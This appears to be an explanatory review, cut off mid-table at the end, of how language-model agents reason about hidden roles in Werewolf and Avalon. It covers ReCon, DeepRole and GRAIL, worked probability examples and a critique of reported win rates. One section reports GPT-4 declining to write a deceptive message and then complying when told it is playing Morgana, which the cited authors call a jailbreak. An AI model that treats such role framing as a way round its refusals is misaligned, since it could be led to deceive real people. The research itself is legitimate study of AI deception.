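# Belief reasoning by language-model agents in Werewolf, Avalon and other hidden-role games

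## Hidden-role games and the beliefs their players must track

In hidden-role games, also called social deduction games, each player draws a secret role that places them on one of two opposing teams. The players then have to use what people say and do to work out who is on which team. Mafia, the oldest of the well-known ones, dates to the 1980s, when Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student in Moscow, began playing it in his department. It later gained a werewolf theme and a second name, Werewolf. Avalon, a board game set at King Arthur's court, came out in 2012, and the video game Among Us in 2018.

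Hidden-role games deliberately divide players into two unequal teams. The smaller team, the informed minority, knows every player's side and wins by deceiving everyone else. The larger team, the uninformed majority, wins by finding the deceivers, but most of its members start out knowing only their own role. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave these games their first general mathematical definition in *Hidden-Role Games*. They see the same structure in a computer network where an attacker controls some machines, and in an AI system that tries to trick a user into trusting its suggestions.

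In recent years researchers have had language models play hidden-role games. A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model the game so far, as one player has seen it, and turns the model's reply into that player's speech, vote or move. Early agents often struggled to infer what other players knew and wanted. A common remedy is a belief module, which is any added prompt step, probability tracker or trained component that makes the agent represent other players' roles or beliefs explicitly. Researchers have reported that such modules make agents better at both lying and catching liars. Since liars and lie-catchers play in the same game, this raises the question of which side gains when both reason this way.

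### Werewolf

Mafia and Werewolf are the same game with different themes. Each night, the werewolves, who know one another, secretly choose a player to kill. Each day, the survivors debate who the werewolves are and vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win when no werewolves remain. The werewolves usually win once they equal or outnumber the remaining villagers, who can then no longer outvote them.

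In most versions, a few villagers have special powers. The seven-player game in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) has two werewolves, three plain villagers, a seer who learns one player's side each night, and a guard who protects one player each night but never the same player two nights in a row. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses nine players: three werewolves, three plain villagers, a seer, a witch who can save the night's victim or poison somebody, and a hunter who may shoot another player when dying.

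The seer's knowledge doesn't help the village until the seer shares it, but sharing it makes the seer the obvious next victim. A werewolf can also claim to be the seer, and the village then has to decide which of the two to believe.

Among Us follows a similar pattern. Crewmates do tasks around a map while a few impostors kill them, and at meetings everyone discusses their suspicions and votes on whom to eject. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adapts the game into a text version for agents.

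### Avalon, and why Merlin has to hide

Avalon has no killing, and every player stays in until the end. The players attempt up to five missions, which some papers call quests. For each mission, a leader proposes a team, and everybody debates the proposal and votes on it. If a majority approves, each team member secretly plays a success or a fail card. Good players must play success, but evil players may play either card, and a single fail card normally makes the mission fail. The good side wins after three successful missions, and the evil side wins after three failed ones. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) describes the five-player version, which has three good players and two evil ones, with team sizes of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3 across the five missions.

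Four special roles matter most:

- **Merlin** is good and learns at the start who the evil players are.
- **The Assassin** is evil. If the good side completes three missions, the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and a correct guess wins the game for evil after all.
- **Percival** is good and sees two players, one of whom is Merlin and the other Morgana, without knowing which is which.
- **Morgana** is evil and tries to pass for Merlin.

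Some games add Mordred, an evil player whom Merlin cannot see.

In Avalon, the good side also has something to conceal. Merlin knows who the evil players are, but if he names them openly, the Assassin can identify him. He therefore has to steer the good side away from them without appearing to know anything, and Percival has to support Merlin without exposing him. *Boosting LLM Agents with Recursive Contemplation for Effective Deception Handling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that fails at this. Playing Merlin, it objects to a proposed team by announcing that it is Merlin and that its instincts point to Player 4. The advice is sound, but it reveals Merlin's identity to the Assassin.

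A module that helps an agent hide what it knows can help the good team as well as the evil one. If good players win more Avalon games with a module, the win rate alone does not show whether they became better at spotting evil players or Merlin became harder to spot.

### First- and second-order belief

A first-order belief is what an agent thinks about another player, such as Eve's belief that there is a 60% chance Bob is a werewolf. A second-order belief is what an agent thinks another player believes, such as Bob's belief that Eve strongly suspects him. Both draw on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to realise that these may differ from one's own.

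Psychologists number orders of belief one level lower than Wang and colleagues do. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* calls the thought that there is a newspaper on the table zero-order, and the thought that Jessica knows about the newspaper first-order. On that count, Eve's suspicion of Bob would be zero-order, because it concerns only which card he drew. In Wang and colleagues' method, ReCon, the agent guesses the other players' roles in the first-order step, and in the second-order step it considers how the others would take a remark it is about to make.

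The two kinds of belief are not equally useful to the two teams. Werewolves already know who the werewolves are, so they don't need to estimate each player's side. First-order beliefs help them only with narrower problems, such as finding the seer or, for the evil team in Avalon, finding Merlin. They most need second-order beliefs about who suspects them and what would calm that person down. Even a small child's lie has this form. At around four, children hiding a toy start to choose deceptive ploys, such as laying a false trail, based on what the other person will come to believe.

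The villagers' basic problem, by contrast, is first-order, and a villager could make some headway on it without considering what others believe. A good villager will still use second-order reasoning, because the meaning of a remark depends on what the speaker is trying to make people think.

### Working out who is evil

In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) pose a small problem that shows how a player can draw inferences from events alone, before anyone speaks. They report that some reasoning models get it wrong.

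Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve are playing, and two of them are evil. An evil player on a mission sabotages it with probability 0.7, independently of any evil teammate. Alice and Bob go on a mission and it fails. Carol and Dave go on the next one, which also fails. How likely is each player to be evil?

There are ten possible evil pairs, or "worlds", all equally likely at the start, so every player has a 0.4 chance of being evil. The first failure means that Alice, Bob or both are evil. The probability then rises to about 0.59 for each of them and falls to about 0.27 for each of the other three.

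The second failure means that Carol or Dave is evil. There are only two evil players, so one must be from the first team and one from the second. Four worlds remain possible: Alice and Carol, Alice and Dave, Bob and Carol, Bob and Dave. The two failures are equally likely in each world (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so each now has probability one quarter. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave each appear in two of the four worlds, so each has a 0.5 probability of being evil. Eve appears in none, so her probability is 0, although she has never been on a mission.

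Now extend the problem. Alice and Carol go on a third mission, and it succeeds. A success rules nothing out, because evil players sometimes hold back, but it does favour some worlds over others:

| Evil pair | Chance that the third mission succeeds | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Carol | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Alice and Dave | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Bob and Carol | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Bob and Dave | 1 | 0.59 |

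The weights in the middle column add up to 1.69, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Alice is evil in the first two worlds, so her probability of being evil falls to 0.39/1.69, or about 0.23. Carol's falls to the same value, and Bob's and Dave's rise to about 0.77.

These are the probabilities for an onlooker, or for Eve. A player who has been on a mission knows more. If Bob is good, he knows after the first failure that Alice is evil, because somebody sabotaged the mission and he did not. Because players have private knowledge like this, a belief module has to reason separately for each of them.

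The calculation also depends on the assumed sabotage probability of 0.7. If evil players sabotage with probability s, Alice's probability of being evil is (1 − s)/(2 − s). This is 0.23 when s is 0.7 but 0.44 when s is 0.2, so at the lower rate a successful mission is only weak evidence that she is good. Eve's probability stays at zero for any s above zero.

Real players vary how often they sabotage. Ellawela had agents built on GPT-5.1 play Avalon in 2026 and found that evil players often let early missions succeed to build trust. They did so in 9 of 12 five-player games when the model reasoned at medium or high effort. At low effort, they did so in none of 6 games in the same experiment and in 27 of 76 across the other experiments. Late in a game, evil players have more reason to sabotage. If two missions have failed and Alice's mission then succeeds, that should clear her almost completely,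 because a third failure would have won the game for evil. Even a first-order reasoner therefore needs some idea of what the evil players want at each stage to estimate how likely each player is to be evil.

### What talk adds, and why it misleads

Missions and votes give players few pieces of evidence. A five-player game may have only three missions, but every proposal comes with a round of discussion. Rahimirad and colleagues note that in these discussions players may contradict themselves, hint at alliances, or let slip something that only an evil player could know.

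As before, Eve multiplies the odds that a player is evil by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an evil player is than a good one to say what that player said. Suppose that after the first failed mission, Bob says he is good and so Alice must be the saboteur, and Alice says the same about Bob. At least one of them is lying, but a good player and an evil player would both say exactly this in that position. The ratio is therefore 1, and the accusations don't change Eve's odds that either player is evil.

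Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) prove in *Mafia* that, in a version of the game with no seer, the citizens cannot do better than eliminating people at random. Whatever the citizens plan to do, the mafia can do too, pretending to be citizens until they hold a majority. The citizens can guarantee random elimination by announcing numbers simultaneously and using the sum to choose the victim. If the mafia imitate citizens perfectly, talk carries no information about who is who. In real games, talk helps the majority to the extent that the minority's imitation is imperfect, so it matters how well an agent misleads (deception production) and how well it identifies those who mislead (deception detection).

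Talk can also make a listener's beliefs less accurate. If she takes a liar's words at face value, she weighs them wrongly as evidence and updates in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues describe an agent playing a loyal servant of Arthur, a good role with no special knowledge. The Assassin proposed swapping a good player for an evil one for the sake of "balance", and the agent agreed that balance was a concern.

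Accusations are especially tricky because they are evidence about both the accuser and the accused. If Carol accuses Dave, a listener may start to suspect Dave, suspect Carol of deflecting blame, or both. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures the changes in suspicion of each player separately.

### The four-cell comparison

Suppose that a team of researchers gives a belief module to the villagers and the villagers win more often. That shows the module is useful to villagers whose opponents lack it. It does not show what would happen if the werewolves had it as well. To find out, one needs the majority's win rate under four conditions, which make up a four-cell comparison:

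| | Minority without the module | Minority with the module |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority without the module** | W00 | W01 |
| **Majority with the module** | W10 | W11 |

The first digit stands for the majority and the second for the minority. All four entries are win rates for the majority, so a low number is good news for the deceivers. Three differences matter:

- The majority's own gain is W10 − W00.
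- The minority's own gain is W00 − W01.
- The net shift is W11 − W00, the change when both sides receive the module.

A positive net shift means that the module favours the detectors overall, and a negative one that it favours the deceivers.

It is tempting to skip the fourth cell and subtract one gain from the other. Take some invented numbers: W00 is 0.40, W10 is 0.55 and W01 is 0.30. The majority gains 15 points when it alone has the module and the minority gains 10, so one might expect a net shift of 5 points in the majority's favour. But W11 could perfectly well be 0.35, a net shift of 5 points the other way. In general,

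net shift = majority's own gain − minority's own gain + (W11 − W10 − W01 + W00).

The term in brackets measures how the two modules interact, and it can't be calculated without the fourth cell. It is probably not zero, because a villager's module may work well against clumsy liars but badly against liars who have thought about how they will sound.

Gao and colleagues ran games under all four conditions. They also warn that win rate is a noisy signal, because a blunder by a teammate or opponent can decide a game regardless of how good an agent's own decisions were. Small samples add to the noise. Rahimirad and colleagues played 20 games for each pairing of agents, so a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 16. A gain of 15 points would be hard to tell from luck. With 200 games per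 pairing, the standard error of the difference falls to 5 points.

### The starting balance

A win rate also means little without knowing the win rate that the rules alone would produce, because hidden-role games usually favor one side and small rule changes shift the balance considerably.

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, works out what happens in Mafia when no one has special powers and every vote falls at random. Let w(n, m) be the mafia's chance of winning with n players left, m of them mafia, at the start of a day. The vote removes a mafioso with probability m/n, and the mafia then kill a citizen, so

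w(n, m) = ((n − m)/n) × w(n − 2, m) + (m/n) × w(n − 2, m − 1).

The mafia's chance of winning is 0 once no mafiosi are left and 1 once mafiosi outnumber citizens. The recurrence gives the citizens a win in about 47% of games with five players and one mafioso, 23% with seven players and two mafiosi, and 11% with nine players and three mafiosi.

Those games begin with a day. If a seven-player game begins with a night instead, and two werewolves win at parity, the village has to eliminate a werewolf at each of its first two votes. If it votes at random, its chances are 2 in 6 and then 1 in 4, so it wins 1 game in 12, or about 8%. The village wins less often because the werewolves move first, not because they lie better.

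*Optimal Strategy in the Werewolf Game* (2024) proves that the werewolves can refine the random strategy into one that is never worse for them and sometimes better. Special roles affect their chances far more than this refinement does. Braverman and colleagues show that a mafia of roughly the square root of the group's size has a fair chance of winning when there are no detectives (their name for seers), but must be a fixed fraction of the group to have the same chance against one detective.

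For Avalon, Carminati and colleagues computed how often the good side wins when it plays as well as possible against the best possible opponents:

| Special roles in play | Good side's win rate, five players | Good side's win rate, six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Merlin | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Merlin, Mordred | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 0.56 | not computed |

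These figures assume that players can exchange private messages, which agents in an open chat cannot do, so they are useful for comparison but do not predict how such agents will perform. Adding Merlin more than doubles the good side's chance of winning. When Merlin is the only role added, that chance exactly equals the probability that the Assassin would miss him with a blind guess among the three or four good players. An ideal good team uses everything Merlin knows without giving the Assassin any clue to who he is.

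Actual agents have fallen far short of that. When Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT play both sides of six-player Avalon, prompted only to reason step by step, the good side won 15% of games. Their games included Percival and Morgana, so the 0.75 for six players with Merlin alone is not an exact comparison, but the added roles cannot explain such a wide gap. In nine-player Mafia with three mafiosi and no special roles, by contrast, a 15% win rate for the village would be better than random voting achieves.

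The starting balance also limits how much each side can gain. If W00 is 0.15, a module for the minority can lower the majority's win rate by at most 15 points, while a module for the majority can raise it by up to 85. Comparing the two gains in points therefore favors the majority's module. Comparing changes in odds is fairer. On that scale, a rise from 15% to 30% is about as large as a fall from 15% to 7%.

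## Recursive contemplation in Avalon

The 15% win rate just mentioned was the baseline for ReCon (Recursive Contemplation), an early belief module that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses a fixed series of prompts that makes an agent reason in private, then reconsider, before it speaks. This is meant to stop good players from believing liars and Merlin from revealing his identity. ReCon needs no training and calculates no probabilities.

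### One turn, step by step

An agent using ReCon first guesses the other players' roles, thinks about its situation and drafts a remark, a stage Wang and colleagues call formulation contemplation. In the next stage, refinement contemplation, the agent predicts how the other roles would react to the draft and then rewrites it. The other players see only the final version.

The table gives each step in symbols and follows Merlin through one turn, using an example from the paper. Merlin is Player 6. Morgana, Player 1, has just claimed to be good and asked to join the team, and a loyal servant has believed her.

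| Step | In symbols | Merlin's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the others' roles | G′ ~ PT1(H, I, G), then G ← G′ | Player 1 is evil. |
| Think in private | T ~ Think(H, I, G′) | He should be careful. |
| Draft a remark | S ~ Speak(T, G′, H, I) | Player 1 can join the team despite being evil. |
| Ask how each role would hear it | O ~ PT2(S, I, H) | Hinting at Player 1's role would expose him. |
| Revise the thought and the remark | T′, S′ ~ Ref(T, S, H, O, I) | He must keep Player 1 off the team subtly. |
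| Speak | H ← H ∪ {S′} | "Player 1 is a bit suspicious, particularly after the previous failed Quest." |

H is the discussion so far, I is the agent's private information from its role, and G is its latest set of role guesses. T is its private thought, S is its draft remark, and O is its analysis of how others would hear the draft. A prime marks a new or revised version. The sign ~ means that the language model generates the item on the left from the items in brackets, following a prompt written for that step. The last line adds the revised remark to the discussion, where the next player will read it.

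The prompts are fairly simple. To guess roles, the agent considers the results of past missions and its own earlier guesses, then labels each new guess "Certain" or "Unknown". These labels express first-order beliefs much more coarsely than the probabilities in the previous section. In response to the second-order prompt, the agent considers how its draft might sound to the other roles and whether it gives away clues to the agent's own role. The revision prompt is worded as if the agent were observing its own player from outside, and the agent judges whether the thought and the remark suit the role and improve the chance of winning.

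The recursion is shallow, since the agent considers what others will make of its remark but not what they think it thinks of them. It carries its role guesses G′ from turn to turn, but produces the second-order analysis O afresh each time and then discards it. Merlin therefore never keeps a running estimate of how strongly the Assassin suspects him. G′ also doesn't feed into O, so the agent considers how an Assassin would react to the draft without being given its own guess about which player is the Assassin.

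### Merlin and Percival in one game

The paper also shows how ReCon and its baseline, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, responded at the same point in a six-player game. Player 1 was the Assassin, Player 2 Merlin, Players 3 and 4 loyal servants, Player 5 Percival and Player 6 Morgana. Players 1 and 2 had gone on the first mission, which succeeded because the Assassin played a success card. Player 3 joined them for the second, which failed with one fail card. Player 4 then proposed a team of Players 1, 2, 4 and 5.

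The chain-of-thought Merlin said that Players 1 and 6 had been rather quiet and that there were at least two evil players in the game. Players 1 and 6 were the two evil players, so the remark was a strong clue to Merlin's identity. The ReCon Merlin did not reveal what he knew. He suggested a "revised" team of himself and Players 1, 4 and 5, but it was identical to the team already proposed and still included the Assassin.

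Wang and colleagues present this as good strategy, because Merlin should not show that he knows who is evil. It does protect him, but it also supports sending a saboteur on the third mission and may confuse Percival. Elsewhere in the paper, they fault a Percival agent for failing to infer, as a skilled human would, that whoever proposes a team with an evil player on it must be Morgana, because Merlin would never propose one. The ReCon Merlin endorsed such a team, so if Percival later learned that Player 1 was evil, the same inference would lead him to mistake Merlin for Morgana.

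Percival's turn shows a similar trade-off. Using chain-of-thought, Percival told everyone that Players 2 and 6 might be Merlin or Morgana. The Assassin knows which player is Morgana, so he could infer that the other was Merlin. Using ReCon, Percival kept this information to himself, but he cast suspicion on Player 3, a loyal servant, and backed the team that included the Assassin.

His suspicion was reasonable. The previous section's method, with a sabotage rate of 0.7 and Percival's knowledge that either Player 2 or Player 6 is Morgana, gives Player 3 a 64% chance of being evil and Player 1 only 19%. The Assassin had avoided suspicion by not sabotaging the first mission.

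In this game, ReCon made the good players better at keeping secrets but didn't help them find the saboteur. ReCon did help with detection in another of the paper's examples. Players 1 and 2 had failed a mission together, and a later mission that included Player 2 had succeeded. Player 1, who was evil, blamed Player 2 for the failure. A loyal servant using ReCon was not persuaded and wanted more proof of Player 1's loyalty.

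These are hand-picked examples, and the overall win rates don't separate the two skills.

### How often the good side won

Wang and colleagues tested ReCon in six-player games with the same roles as in the example above. They ran it on ChatGPT and Claude 2, both from 2023. They also tried a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, but it consistently failed to format its votes correctly.

ReCon was tested on the good side against an evil side that used chain-of-thought. When ReCon was tested on the evil side, the good side also used ReCon. The stated reason was that evil has an advantage in Avalon, which a stronger good team was meant to offset.

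| Good side | Evil side | Good side's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, GPT-3.5 | Chain-of-thought | 15.0% |
| Chain-of-thought, GPT-4 | Chain-of-thought | 40.0% |
| ReCon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Chain-of-thought | 83.3% |
| Chain-of-thought, Claude 2 | Chain-of-thought | 45.0% |
| ReCon, Claude 2 | Chain-of-thought | 73.7% |

The samples were small. The Claude figures come from about 40 games per condition, and the ChatGPT percentages fit totals of about 20, such as 3 wins in 20 for 15.0% and 15 in 18 for 83.3%. A jump that large is still very unlikely to be luck. Wang and colleagues used Barnard's test, which compares two sets of wins and losses, and got a p-value of about 0.00003 for ChatGPT. For Claude, the p-value was 0.048 after about the first 20 games, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The gap stayed about the same size when they roughly doubled the number of games.

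The baseline was also weak, so a module had a lot of room to help. Chat models of that generation played good roles worse than a simple bot did. In *AvalonBench* (2023), a benchmark for language models playing Avalon, the better of ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2 won 22.2% of its games on the good side, compared with 38.2% for the bot. On the evil side, it won 66.7%, compared with 61.8% for the bot.

Another problem is that the ChatGPT version of ReCon used a better model than its baseline. GPT-3.5 wrote the first thoughts and drafts and GPT-4 revised them, whereas the baseline, with a 15.0% win rate for the good side, used GPT-3.5 alone. To check this, Wang and colleagues ran chain-of-thought entirely on GPT-4, and the good side won 40.0% of games. A better model could therefore account for 25 of the 68 points between the baseline and ReCon's 83.3%. The remaining 43 points are still a large gain.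 In the Claude comparison, which doesn't involve two versions of GPT, ReCon added about 29 points.

### Which steps mattered

Wang and colleagues removed one part at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows the win rates for Claude and, for ChatGPT, the p-value of each version's advantage over chain-of-thought. A small p-value is strong evidence that the version outperformed chain-of-thought.

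| Version | Claude 2, good side: win rate | ChatGPT, good side: p-value | ChatGPT, evil side: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 45.0% | – | – |
| ReCon without the role-guessing step | 52.6% | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| ReCon without the listener's-view step | 60.0% | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| ReCon without the refinement stage | 63.9% | 0.018 | 0.548 |
| ReCon without the formulation stage | 57.9% | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
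| Full ReCon | 73.7% | 0.00003 | 0.0016 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking matters most for good players and refinement matters most for evil players. The ChatGPT results fit this conclusion. Good players' advantage over the baseline shrank most when they stopped guessing roles or stopped considering their listeners' perspective. Evil players' advantage disappeared only when they could not revise.

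Evil players who revised their remarks without first imagining how others would hear them still clearly beat the baseline. This is surprising, because deceivers should need second-order beliefs the most. They seem to have benefited more from revising than from thinking about their audience.

The evil players may instead have benefited from GPT-4, which did the revising, so removing the refinement stage also removed the stronger model. Their results could therefore show only that GPT-4 lies better than GPT-3.5. For good players, ReCon still beat the GPT-3.5 baseline without refinement (p = 0.018), when it no longer had GPT-4's help. Guessing roles and thinking privately therefore seem to help good players even when the model stays the same.

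The finer rankings are not reliable. With about 40 games per version, the difference between two Claude win rates has a standard error of about 11 points, which is too large to tell whether role-guessing matters more than imagining the listener's view. Unexpectedly, removing the whole refinement stage lowered Claude's win rate slightly less than removing only the listener's-view step within it.

### Rating the remarks

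Win rates say little about what the agents did differently, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge individual responses. They took the prompts that good players received over 20 ChatGPT games and collected a response to each from four methods: full ReCon, ReCon without each of its two stages, and chain-of-thought. This produced more than 2,300 responses. GPT-4 compared them in pairs and chose the better one on each of six qualities:

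- concealment, or not exposing what the player should hide
- logic
- contribution to the team's success
- persuasiveness
- information
- creativity

GPT-4 preferred ReCon to chain-of-thought on all six measures, but ReCon's persuasiveness was lower than Wang and colleagues had expected. They concluded from the game logs that agents who think before speaking are more concise and make fewer rousing appeals such as "Let's unite!" This could hurt their play, because a good player has to win votes as well as reason correctly. The good side's win rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8% when ReCon agents had to talk like people, and to 70.0% when they also had to think like people, though differences of that size could be due to chance.

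The concealment ratings show how the two stages depend on each other. Removing either perspective step from the full method lowered every score. But when an agent had no refinement stage, removing its role-guessing step did not make it worse at concealment. This is plausibly because an agent that has just written out who is Merlin and who is Morgana has more information it could reveal by accident, and needs to review its draft to catch the leak. In one example from the paper, Merlin's draft warned the others about "Player 3, who is Morgana", while the revised remark did not mention Player 3 and recommended considering Players 4 and 5.

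These ratings cover only good players, so they don't measure how well ReCon helps an evil player lie. GPT-4 also rated text that GPT-4 had revised, so the ratings may be biased towards its own style.

Twelve people who knew Avalon checked the judgements, reading 18 cases each. They fully agreed with all six of GPT-4's scores in 56 of the 216 cases (26%) and mostly agreed in another 102, a combined 73%. Wang and colleagues show that this is far above 50%. But the readers saw the scores before saying whether they agreed, which makes agreement easier than if they had chosen the better remark themselves.

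### Tracking false beliefs outside the game

Wang and colleagues also tested ReCon on BigToM, a benchmark of short stories about what characters believe. Unlike Avalon, BigToM has questions with right answers. In one story, Noor thinks a pitcher contains oat milk, but a coworker has replaced it with almond milk. Some questions ask what a character like Noor believes, some ask what the character will do, and others ask what belief explains the character's action.

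| Average accuracy | LLaMA-7B-Chat | LLaMA-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Tree-of-thoughts | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| ReCon after formulation only | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Full ReCon | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Tree-of-thoughts, in which the model writes several plans and evaluates them before it answers, did not do noticeably better than chain-of-thought, and neither did the first half of ReCon. Nearly all of ReCon's gain came from the refinement stage, especially with the larger model. With ReCon, the larger model improved by 10 to 16 points over chain-of-thought when it had to work out a belief or predict an action, but by only 3 to 6 points when it had to infer a belief from an action.

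That last kind of question is the closest to catching a liar, which also requires inferring what people know from what they do. Nobody in these stories is trying to mislead anyone, either. The BigToM results are therefore good evidence that a second look helps a model track beliefs, but weak evidence about deception.

### GPT-4 refuses to deceive, then deceives

A belief module would not help the evil side much if the underlying model refused to lie. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a message to deceive others, it declined. It complied when they told it that it was Morgana in a game of Avalon and asked for a message that would make the others think it was Merlin. They describe this as a jailbreak, a way around a model's safety training. In their view, the training taught GPT-4 to avoid deceptive content but not deceptive reasoning.

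A more innocent explanation is that bluffing in Avalon is part of a game everyone has agreed to play. A person who would refuse to help with a scam might happily play Morgana. The message was also mild. Morgana said she had a strong feeling about a few players and urged everyone to trust their intuitions, but she never claimed to be Merlin. Still, the example shows that safety training was not holding the evil side back in these games.

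An agent can be willing to deceive but bad at it. In a complete game printed in an appendix, the Assassin suggests changing a proposed team, then explains aloud that this will hide its evil motive, "keeping me shielded from suspicion". None of the good players comments on this.

### When both sides have ReCon

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReCon could help people refine deceptive techniques, but they argue that it helps the good side more. They support this by comparing games in which both sides used the same method. When both sides used chain-of-thought, good won 15.0% of games and evil won 85.0%. Wang and colleagues give win rates of 19.4% for good and 70.6% for evil when both sides used ReCon.

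The second pair adds up to only 90%, although Avalon has no draws. The net shift in the good side's favour is 4.4 points if the good side's figure is right, or 14.4 points if the evil side's figure is right, since good would then have won the remaining 29.4%.

The appendices do not discuss the discrepancy, but their details suggest a misprint. Unfinished games are an unlikely cause, because no total below 100 games would produce both percentages, and the paper's samples were far smaller. Evil's 70.6% win rate corresponds to 12 wins in 17 games. That leaves good with 5 wins, or 29.4%, which differs from the printed 19.4% by one digit. A true rate of 19.4% would need at least 31 games.

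The significance tests support the same conclusion. Chain-of-thought evil players won about 3 of 18 games against ReCon. Comparing that with 12 wins in 17 games gives a p-value of about 0.001, close to the 0.0016 in the appendix. If evil had won 80.6% of 31 games, the p-value would have been about a hundred times smaller. The paper has at least one similar slip, giving the same BigToM score as 0.70 in one table and 0.79 in another.

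The 83.3% success rate must be for good-side ReCon against chain-of-thought evil, which fills a third cell of the four-cell comparison. Wang and colleagues compare it with the good side's 15.0% baseline, and they used chain-of-thought opponents whenever they tested ReCon on the good side. Evil-side ReCon won 70.6% of its games.

| Good side's win rate | Evil without ReCon | Evil with ReCon |
|---|---|---|
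| **Good without ReCon** | 15.0% | not run |
| **Good with ReCon** | 83.3% | 29.4% (printed as 19.4%) |

The good side gained 68 points when only it had ReCon. When the evil side had it too, the good side lost 54 of those points, or about four-fifths of the gain. With the printed 19.4%, the loss would be 64 points, or 94%.

This clearly shows the interaction described in the previous section. Subtracting the evil side's largest possible gain, 15 points, from 83.3% would predict a win rate of about 68% for good when both sides have ReCon, but the actual rate was less than half that. ReCon was very effective, but much less so against opponents who had thought about how they sounded.

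The ethics argument therefore depends on the remaining net shift of about 14 points. With 20 games in one condition and 17 in the other, the standard error is also about 14 points, so the true difference could easily be zero or slightly negative. The case is even weaker with the printed figure. The evidence for the drop from 83.3% to 29.4% is much stronger than the evidence for the rise from 15.0% to 29.4%.

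Moving both sides from chain-of-thought to ReCon also introduced GPT-4 to both teams, so a real shift in the results might reflect the better model rather than the better method. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-4 with chain-of-thought on both sides, which would have separated the two effects. In 2025, Rahimirad and colleagues ran ReCon against itself on GPT-4.1 in a version of Avalon without Merlin, and the good side won 3 of 20 games.

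Even a real positive shift might come from Merlin hiding better, and not from good players detecting more.

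## Tracking hidden roles with explicit probabilities

ReCon leaves every judgement about who is evil to the language model. Other agents use an approach that predates language-model players, keeping these first-order beliefs outside the model as numbers that a separate program updates after each vote or mission.

### DeepRole, which played without talking

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, presented DeepRole, an agent that plays five-player Avalon with Merlin and the Assassin. It neither reads nor sends chat messages. The roles can be dealt in 60 ways (ten possible evil pairs, times three possible Merlins, times two possible Assassins), and DeepRole keeps a probability for each.

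After each public event, DeepRole multiplies the probability of each deal by the chance that players with those roles would have acted as they did. It takes that chance from its own strategy, which it learned by playing against copies of itself. It then sets the probability of impossible deals to zero, because considering the players one at a time doesn't rule them all out. For example, if Alice and Bob go on a mission together and it fails, at least one of them must be evil, but a deal in which both are good can still fit each player's actions when considered separately.

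Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole on ProAvalon, a website where people play Avalon. Playing with four humans, DeepRole won 60.0% of its 80 games, while humans who took the fifth seat won 48.1%. Its win rate was above the human average on both sides, at 51.4% to 40.3% when good and 67.4% to 59.7% when evil. With only about 40 games on each side, though, either gap could be due to chance.

The good side won 34.4% of games when DeepRole filled all five seats and 40.3% when humans did. So there is no sign that giving every player the tracker helped the good side, though the comparison is rough because only the humans could talk.

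### How GRAIL estimates who is evil

In 2025, Rahimirad and colleagues combined a tracker of this kind with a language model. In their agent, GRAIL (Graph Reasoning Agent Informed through Language), the language model reads and writes the chat, a probability model tracks roles, and a fixed rule determines the votes. GRAIL plays six-player Avalon with four good players, two evil players and no special roles. The missions take 2, 3, 4, 3 and 4 players, so the only four-player team without an evil player is the four good players.

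The probability model is a factor graph, which links unknown variables to functions, called factors, that score combinations of their values. There are six role variables, r₁ to r₆, each equal to 0 for a good player and 1 for an evil one. One factor is a hard constraint that equals 1 if the six variables add up to 2 and 0 otherwise, so any role assignment without exactly two evil players has probability zero.

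The other factors come from a small neural network, which estimates each player's probability of being evil from the team, votes and result of every mission so far. Rahimirad and colleagues trained it on 104,423 games from two online collections, without the chat. They hid the later missions in each game so that the network would learn to make estimates for games still in progress. Its performance levelled off between about 2,500 and 5,000 training games, at an F1 score of about 0.61. F1 combines the share of evil players the network identifies with the share of its "evil" labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

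The network judges each player separately, so its estimates may not fit with there being two evil players. GRAIL reconciles them with max-product belief propagation. Variables and factors repeatedly pass each other numbers, called messages, that express how well each value fits with everything else. They stop when the numbers settle or after 20 rounds. For each player, the result compares the most plausible deal in which that player is evil, with weight m₁, and the most plausible deal in which that player is good, with weight m₀. GRAIL's belief is then

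b = m₁ / (m₁ + m₀).

With six players, one can do this by hand. Suppose the agent is Frank, who knows he is good, and the network gives the invented estimates in the second column below. Frank turns each estimate into odds, so Alice's 0.70 becomes 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. The weight of a pair is the product of its two players' odds: 3.5 for Alice and Bob, 1.56 for Alice and Carol, 1.0 for Bob and Carol, and so on. The best pair that includes Carol has weight 1.56 and the best pair without her has 3.5, so Frank's belief about Carol is 1.56/(1.56 + 3.5), or 0.31.

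| Player | Network's estimate | Belief with the constraint | After suspicious chat from Carol, β = 0.15 | The same, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
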